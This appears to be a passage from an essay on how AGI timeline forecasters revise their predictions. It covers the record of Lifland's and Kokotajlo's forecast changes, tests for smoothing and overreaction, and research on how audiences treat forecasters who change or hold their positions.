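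Other changes came largely from talking to people. Lifland forgot exactly why he shortened his median in mid-2024, but thought it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had tried to correct for the tendency of people in AI safety to expect AGI early, so he may have shortened his median partly because he was no longer correcting as much. In August 2025 Kokotajlo reported a median of the end of 2029 after what he called a good conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, and did not cite any new measurement as the reason.

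Forecasters often revise for several reasons that are hard to separate. Kokotajlo suspected that Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling had persuaded him to move his forecast to 2028 only because events, such as slowing gains from the initial stage of training, had already shaped his intuitions. The same modelling led Lifland to move his forecast earlier. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians shrank from about 30 years in 2021 to three in April 2025, partly because they worked on the same model.

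### The lengthening of 2025 and the shortening of 2026

Lifland's median moved later by four years between April and November 2025. He attributed the first two years to corrections to the model and to a finding that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The other two came from the early results of a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explained that the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

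Most of this lengthening seems to have come from changes to the models rather than disappointing news about AI. Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in his scenario. But Epoch AI compared the year's results with predictions that 421 people had made around the start of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and a set of very hard mathematics problems, and too low by nearly half for AI companies' revenue. Those who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so forecasters had little reason from these results to prefer either group's timelines.

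METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing a single input to the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That input determines whether time horizons grow at an accelerating rate. A forecaster who revises that one judgement can therefore shift the date more than a year of news would.

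New events explain more of the April 2026 shortening, but not all of it. The AI Futures Project had added measurements of three new AI models, switched to a new version of METR's time horizons, and analysed older data further. The two forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every four months or so instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at a steady four months each. His median for the Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half, so this judgement may account for up to a third of the change.

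In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly, but that they felt somewhat more confident because their evidence and modelling had improved. A table of medians would show the slight shift but not the added confidence.

The November update was much larger, and harder to compare with the earlier dates because its headline was about the superhuman AI researcher, while the medians in the table are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues gave that milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts their medians around the end of 2027. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in *AI 2027*. One of the main reasons they had lengthened their forecasts in 2025 was that they expected less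 of this early speed-up, and METR's estimate went against that expectation.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up on a multiplicative scale, the bottom of that range implies a speed-up due to AI of about 1.2 times (1.3^0.8) rather than 1.7, which would have been much less surprising. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Naam also found that from June to October, the length of real work tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

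Lifland and his colleagues could not confidently explain why their model had been so wrong. Until they can, they should expect another large revision, though they can't know in which direction.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for a fixed date illustrate the movement test. In January 2025 he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but this later fell to about 20%, according to Lifland's AXRP interview. Suppose Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, was at the top of its 35–65% range in November 2026. If the fall to 20% and the rise to 65% each count as a single move, his total squared movement was 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, while his uncertainty, p(1 − p), fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. That would suggest he moves too much. However, the total would be lower if he made either move in several steps, as he may well have done. This is also only one question, and the November figure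 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which the earlier figures may not have assumed. The comparison is therefore only a reason for him to check the size of his updates on other questions.

### How Lifland adjusts his model

If a forecaster expects people to find mistakes in her model, and knows in which direction those mistakes probably bias her forecast, she should adjust for them in advance. Lifland makes such adjustments and publishes their size.

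In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, about a year and a half later than his model's output. His median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought progress between the two milestones would be faster than the model predicted because the model left out AI's potential to automate hardware research and the wider economy. Together, his two adjustments cut the time between the milestones from about six years to three.

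Because Lifland published his adjustments, readers can work out how his forecast should change when the model improves. If a new version included automated hardware research and its date for the second milestone moved a year earlier, Lifland should move his own date by much less than a year, because he has already allowed for most of the change. In August he again moved his Automated Coder date later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than he had for the *AI 2027* model, because he and his colleagues had tested the new one more thoroughly. This allowance should shrink as testing continues, and it would look suspicious if it changed by just enough to keep his final date the same.

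### Small steps and smoothed ones

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The most accurate forecasters tended to update often and by small amounts, while the less skilled ones tended to reaffirm their first forecast or make rare, large changes.

Splitting a large update into pieces won't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. The people who moved in small steps got much of their advantage from better initial forecasts, which left them with less to correct. Their questions also usually resolved within months, with steady news in the meantime. Someone forecasting AGI may see no relevant news for weeks and then read a report that justifies a 15-point change.

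A forecaster who gets news that justifies a 15-point change, but moves her forecast three points a month for five months, is smoothing. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a simple test for this in repeated forecasts of the same event. Each revision should be uncorrelated with the one before it. If upward revisions tend to follow upward ones, the forecaster is responding to news too slowly, and if they tend to follow downward ones, she is overreacting. Nordhaus found a good deal of smoothing in published forecasts, and thought that people accept surprising news only gradually.

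Lifland's medians have some of this pattern. He revised them seven times between 2021 and November 2025, moving them earlier the first five times and later the last two. In five of the six consecutive pairs, both revisions went in the same direction. Coin flips would produce at least that many matches about 11% of the time, so the pattern alone is weak evidence, and the changes of definition make it weaker. But Lifland also wrote in his notes that he might have moved to 2038 in January 2024 partly because he was still digesting Cotra's 2022 revision.

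Todd found that his forecasts from March 2025, like almost everyone else's, had been too slow. Smoothing would produce errors that all run in one direction, but so could one large surprise, because all these forecasts covered the same 18 months. Someone who now makes every forecast a little faster to compensate is assuming that smoothing caused the errors.

Hurricane forecasters deliberately revise their forecasts gradually. The US National Hurricane Center normally issues a new forecast every six hours, and its staff usually shift the official track only part of the way towards the latest computer models. The tracks predicted by the models often shift one way and then back again, and a forecast that followed every shift would confuse people who are deciding whether to evacuate.

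Whether that counts as smoothing depends on what the forecasters believe. Suppose the models move a storm's landfall 100 miles west, and on average half of such a shift disappears in the next run. Forecasters who then move the official track 50 miles are publishing their best estimate. If they are convinced of the full 100 miles but publish 50 to avoid alarming people, they are giving the public a track they expect to change. Careful readers may still learn this from the centre's written discussions, which sometimes warn that further shifts in the same direction may follow.

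AI forecasters face the same choice whenever they rebuild a model. In late 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later as results came in from their new model, and by April they had reversed a good part of the change. They would have done better to move only halfway, but unlike hurricane forecasters, they had no long record of model revisions from which to learn this. A forecaster who makes a smaller revision because new models are unreliable should also publish the model's output, so that readers can judge whether the forecaster is being cautious or is just reluctant to change the forecast.

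### Explaining changed and unchanged judgements

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to say whether a major judgement is consistent with their previously published analysis, changes it, or is their first on the subject. They have to explain how new information or different reasoning led to the judgement. The explanation can be short but must avoid boilerplate. In regular products such as daily crisis reports, analysts must point out changes but don't have to confirm judgements that stay the same.

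The standard is useful to forecasters partly because it also covers unchanged judgements. A forecaster who still says 60% after a year may have learned nothing new, received strong evidence in both directions, or stopped looking. A reader needs to know which to decide whether to rely on her.

Forecasters also have to write down their explanations promptly. When Lifland reconstructed his history in 2026, he wrote "I forget" about his reasons for two of the changes. Those two account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median shortened between 2021 and April 2025.

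Some forecasters already keep useful records of their revisions and errors. Lifland and Jurkovic kept the original result of their time-horizon model and added the updated one beneath it. Readers can see that the median went from 2027 to 2029, and that the top of the 80% range went from 2039 to 2052, a much larger change that a list of medians would not show. When Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their estimate of how fast reality was moving compared with *AI 2027*, they added a dated note and kept the old figure. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author wrote that he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long.

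Forecasters should also record changes of mind that weren't prompted by news. One forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, first said their views were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. On reflection, they moved to slightly longer timelines, close to Lifland's, and said these views weren't very stable. Readers can reasonably treat such a forecast as approximate.

A log entry should give the exact claim, including its definition and any conditions, with the old and new credences side by side. It should then divide the change by cause. Our forecaster's entry after one year might look like this:

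| AGI by the end of 2035, if nobody deliberately slows development | Credence |
|---|---|
| Last year | 60% |
| A year passed without AGI | −2 points |
| New measurements of AI at work | +6 points |
| Corrected a bug in her model | −5 points |
| Gave weight to an expert who disagrees | −4 points |
| This year | 55% |

The first change follows from her old forecast. She had given AGI a 4% chance of arriving during the year, and it didn't arrive, so her 60% becomes (60 − 4)/96, or about 58%. Readers can use the other rows to see which parts of her revision apply to them. Someone who never used her model can ignore the bug, and someone who has already heard from the expert shouldn't count him again. Only the new measurements are news about AI itself, and they raised her probability of AGI by 2035, although her overall forecast went down.

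A forecaster should record her model's output separately from her adjustments to it, and give probabilities for two or three fixed dates as well as a median. If her forecast changed because a definition changed, she should recalculate the old forecast under the new definition, or say that she can't. She should also link to the evidence and say if the important parts are secret, since she may have to revise again when they become public.

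The entry should end with a rule for updating on the next piece of evidence she expects, giving her new forecast for each possible result. If those forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, don't average 55%, she should change the 55% before publishing.

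## How audiences treat forecasters who change or hold their position

A log of revisions records what a forecaster told the public, which may differ from what she believed. Cotra admitted that a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, and Hassabis admitted that he has used some urgent language to make governments pay attention. Both remarks describe a reason to publish something other than what one believes, though neither shows that a published number was false. Economists have worked out what forecasters would say if they cared mainly about looking skilled, and psychologists have tested whether audiences punish people who change their minds.

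### Agreeing with whoever spoke first

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore what they know themselves. Forecasters can do the same. Suppose Clara and then David must say publicly whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and everyone starts at 50%. Half of all forecasters are skilled, but nobody, including the forecasters themselves, knows which half. A skilled forecaster's research points to the right answer 80% of the time, while an unskilled one's is no better than a coin toss. Skilled forecasters also think alike, so their research always points the same way, even when it is wrong.

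1. Clara's research points to yes, and she says so.
2. David's research points to no. The two findings cancel out, which leaves him at 50%.
3. If David says no, the public will conclude that he and Clara can't both be skilled. When 2035 arrives, it will give him a 53% chance of being skilled if he was right and 13% if he was wrong, for an average of 33%.
4. If he says yes, and the public takes him to be sincere, those figures become 65% and 46%, for an average of about 56%.

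David therefore says yes, as he would have if his research had agreed with Clara's. Anyone who understands his incentives will learn nothing from his answer, so the two forecasts together are no more informative than Clara's alone. Keynes remarked in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally. That is a little too strong for David, who would gain slightly more from being right alone than from being wrong with Clara, but can't risk being wrong alone.

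Scharfstein and Stein thought the result depended on skilled people making the same mistakes. If skilled forecasters' errors were independent, David would expect a reputation of 45% whichever answer he gave, so he would have no reason to copy. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this indifference comes from the special case the model assumed, which here means starting at exactly even odds. If everyone starts at 60% for yes, David expects 48% from agreeing with Clara and 42% from contradicting her, even with independent errors. He should also bet on yes in that case, since the two findings leave him at 60%. The public loses only his independent impression, which it couldn't have got from Clara.

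*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* looked for herding among stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability. The results broadly fitted its model, in which people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake. If people who forecast AI behave the same way, a newcomer's agreement with the prevailing date adds less evidence than a well-known forecaster's.

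### Bold at first, stubborn later

A forecaster who speaks repeatedly has to worry about her own past statements. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. He exaggerates his own information at first, but eventually becomes too conservative and is unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives.

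The reason is that skilled and ordinary people revise by different amounts at different times. Suppose all forecasters begin with the same guess for the date of AGI, which is typically wrong by ten years. Each year, a forecaster's research gives her a fresh estimate. A skilled forecaster's estimates are typically off by 8 years and an ordinary one's by 16. If both update correctly, their revisions will typically be this large:

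| Revision | Skilled forecaster | Ordinary forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.8 years | 5.3 years |
| Second | 3.8 years | 4.0 years |
| Third | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Fifth | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

A skilled forecaster makes a larger first revision because her research deserves more weight, and by the third revision she has less left to correct. An audience judging skill will therefore be impressed by a large first revision but will take a large later one as a sign that the earlier forecasts were poor. An ordinary forecaster who wants to seem skilled has reason to overstate her first revision and understate the rest.

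Honest revisions also get smaller over time, so small late changes don't prove that a forecaster is protecting herself. Nordhaus's test for smoothing can help distinguish honest revision from self-protection, because a forecaster who holds back part of each revision tends to keep revising in the same direction.

Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, described conditions under which changing one's mind is a sign of ability. An adviser gives an early report and a final one, and then everyone learns the truth. Changing one's mind can be a good sign when the smart adviser's information is better at the start and also improves faster. The mediocre adviser's first report is a guess, so his later information contradicts it half the time. He may repeat the guess anyway, because being right twice would earn him the highest reputation, even though being wrong twice would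 earn him the lowest. The smart adviser trusts his new information enough to follow it. When mediocre advisers repeat contradicted guesses often enough, the people who change their minds are more likely to be smart.

Li found that this works best when the adviser's accuracy matters a great deal, as in wars and major economic reforms. Audiences value consistency more when the decision depends only on which way the reports point. Forecasts of AGI arguably belong in the first group, but the audience Li considers learns the truth soon after the final report. An audience that must wait until 2035 can't yet tell a forecaster who has learned something from one who was guessing all along.

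Asking the adviser for a single final report would remove the temptation to look consistent, but it would also lose the early information. Asking for both reports at the end would not help, because he would give his final opinion twice. A forecaster who reveals her old forecasts only after revising them has the same problem, because readers can trust an old number only if she published it at the time.

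### Answering to an audience before and after committing

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers would stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation, either with someone whose politics they didn't know or with someone they knew to be liberal or conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and the rest wrote them down afterwards.

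Coders then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who recognised competing considerations without connecting them scored 3.

| Expected audience | Wrote thoughts before committing | Wrote thoughts after committing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

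People who had not yet taken a position and didn't know what their audience thought were the most willing to consider objections. Once people had taken a position, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler. Taking a position did not have this effect on people who expected to stay anonymous.

Participants who wrote their thoughts before marking their positions shifted towards their audience's views when they knew its politics. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when anonymous. Those who marked their positions first hardly shifted, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to move towards an audience almost automatically. It seems that people first had to imagine how the other person saw the issue.

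In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock called some shifts of this kind "elastic-band" shifts, because people snap back once the audience has gone. A forecaster who says 2029 to AI researchers and 2040 to economists may be doing this, and readers could see the pattern in a dated log of every public forecast.

In the experiment, people's thinking was simplest when they had to defend a position they had already committed to, as a forecaster does when she answers a critic. Stock analysts who have made extreme calls also tend to stand by them when the evidence goes against them, which makes them less accurate on average. The experiment suggests that a forecaster will take objections more seriously if, before she publishes, she writes them down for readers whose views she can't predict.

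The differences were modest, though, and even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 out of 7. The participants also gave opinions on policy, which nobody could score as right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that complex thinking was more accurate. A National Academies review cites other studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates match outcomes better, and some in which it made people defensive and more committed to failing projects.

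### Seven defences of a failed forecast

Tetlock later studied how political experts explained their failed predictions. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists seven common defences. Any of them can be correct, but experts relied on them mostly when they had been wrong. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they really had.

| Defence | When a forecaster can fairly use it |
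|---|---|
| "The conditions I assumed didn't hold" | She published the condition beforehand, and outsiders can see that it failed |
| "Something unforeseeable intervened" | She had explicitly excluded events of that kind; otherwise her probability should have allowed for them |
| "It almost happened" | Her critics would accept the evidence that it was close, and she treats her own narrow successes the same way |
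| "Only the timing was off" | Her published distribution gave later dates a substantial probability, and she now states a new date |
| "Nobody can predict such things" | Her original forecast was equally uncertain, and she claims no credit for predictions that came true |
| "It was the right mistake to make" | She said beforehand which error would be worse; this can justify her advice, but not her probability |
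| "An unlikely thing happened" | Over many forecasts, events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time |

The timing defence is most tempting for forecasters of AI because they can always point to a later date. Suppose 2035 ends without AGI. The forecaster gave that outcome a 40% chance and the expert who disagreed with her gave it 80%, so he gains one bit under Christiano's scoring method. If AGI arrives in 2037, she can fairly say that her median was only three years early, but she still loses the bit because the question was about 2035.

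In one documented case, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been slower than in their scenario. They were in effect saying that the timing was off. This defence was fair because they had published measurable predictions and used the slower pace to work out new dates, which critics can check in turn. It would become worthless if they responded to every later miss only by assuming a still slower pace.

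Forecasters should judge near misses and narrow successes by the same standard. In 2024 Google's AI finished one point short of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, so anybody who had predicted gold that year could reasonably say it almost happened. A forecaster who mentions this should also mention that the two gold medals of 2025 almost didn't happen, since both models scored exactly the minimum.

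Karnofsky could use the "right mistake" defence to justify preparing for AGI by 2036 even at a 10% chance, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. But it wouldn't have justified publishing a forecast of 30% if he believed the chance was 10%.

### What revising costs

The best evidence about admitting mistakes comes from research on scientists. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists about imagined cases in which other researchers failed to reproduce a finding. The scientists overestimated how much this would damage a reputation. They thought better of a scientist who then admitted the finding was wrong than of one who didn't.

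Other audiences may be harsher. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) reports an experiment and its replication in which members of the public and students read about a social scientist whose study had failed to replicate. They judged the scientist less competent, less likable and less honest, and doubted the rest of the scientist's work. The experiment measured the effect of being wrong, not of admitting it, so this finding is compatible with the other result. Together, the two studies suggest that a forecaster shouldn't expect admitting a failed forecast to undo the damage, but that denying the failure will probably make the damage worse, at least among experts.

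Research on leaders points the other way. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants on people who stick with a course of action despite poor prospects. Observers considered such people more trustworthy than those who changed course, and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust was justified, since the people who persisted later returned 15% more money than those who hadn't. People were just as likely to persist in private as in public, so they weren't simply performing for an audience, though they may have internalized how others would judge them.

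Those experiments measured trust that someone will treat you fairly with your money. A leader who abandons a project may let down people who relied on her to finish it, but a forecaster hasn't promised to stick to her forecast, and readers mainly need her to be accurate. Still, some readers will judge her as they would a leader, particularly if they chose a career or gave money because of her forecast.

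Weather forecasts are a closer comparison. In *The Impact of Inconsistent Forecasts on Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2018), participants saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of how much snow would fall by Wednesday. They rated their trust and decided whether to close schools, losing points if they kept schools open and at least six inches fell. The first experiment had 363 participants. The two forecasts in an inconsistent pair differed by 1.5 inches on average, and half of these changes crossed the six-inch threshold, so they could change the decision.

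*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports that inconsistent forecasts reduced trust, but inaccurate ones usually reduced it more. Suppose a forecaster on Monday predicts two inches of snow, learns on Tuesday that four is more likely, and six inches then fall. If she stuck to two inches to seem consistent, she would be off by four inches instead of two. By this evidence, she would probably lose more trust than she saved.

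Inconsistency may not even reduce trust. In a later experiment, the same researchers gave some participants the probability of six inches or more alongside the predicted amount. Those participants lost less trust when forecasts were wrong. Unexpectedly, participants trusted inconsistent forecasts slightly more than consistent ones, perhaps because they took a changed forecast as a sign that the outcome was uncertain.

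Forecasters who change their AGI dates can look inconsistent years before anyone can tell whether they were right to change them. With a snow forecast, everyone can see which version was closer as soon as the day arrives. In January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AGI dates later. Newspapers reported the change within days, but nobody will know for years whether it made him more accurate. Predictions that resolve sooner can shorten that wait, which is one reason to publish them together with a distant date.

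Forecasters probably lose the least trust when they revise before the outcome, attach a probability, and give a reason that readers can check. The weather studies support revising before the outcome and attaching a probability, though only for small changes over a day or two. If the forecast has already failed, admitting it early seems better than waiting until others force the admission. Halac and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, explain why people wait anyway. A manager who would lose reputation by recognising a failure may keep a bad project going.

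A forecaster may also be able to keep some of the trust that people give to leaders who persist if she announces in advance how she will respond to METR's next measurement and then does so, because she would be keeping a commitment even as she changed her estimate. None of these experiments tested this approach, but it would separate changing an estimate from breaking a commitment, which the research on leaders doesn't do.

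### Rewarding people for changing their minds

Communities that care about accuracy often try to make it easier for people to change their minds by praising them for it. EA NYC, an effective altruism group in New York, held an evening of short talks on the theme "Something I Changed My Mind About". The theme left out cases where someone had examined a question carefully and kept the same view.

Praise for changing one's mind can distort forecasts as much as punishment does. If a forecaster goes from 60% to 40% after a critic's essay and back to 60% a month later, her audience may congratulate her twice for open-mindedness, even though she is back where she started. The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model exaggerates his early responses for a similar reason, because a large response makes him look well informed. In Li's model, changing one's mind is a sign of ability only as long as mediocre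 advisers prefer to gamble on repeating their first report. If audiences applaud every change, mediocre advisers will change their minds too, and a revision will no longer indicate ability.

Scoring does little to discourage forecasters from shifting their published forecasts to look responsive. A forecaster who believes 60% but publishes 50% worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.24 to 0.25, and she may easily value the applause more than that. Augenblick and Rabin's movement test is better suited to detecting this if she does it often. Moving from 60% to 40% and back adds 0.08 to her squared movement but leaves her no more certain, so a dozen such reversals would stand out.

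The objection is a good reason to stop praising forecasters merely for changing their forecasts, but it doesn't justify going back to punishing them for it. Whether or not a forecaster changed her number, an audience can ask what evidence she looked at, what likelihood ratio she gave it, and whether her new number follows from the old one. If she read the critic's essay closely, judged that its evidence was about equally likely whether or not the event would happen, and stayed at 60%, she updated correctly and deserves as much credit as someone who moved 20 points for a good reason.
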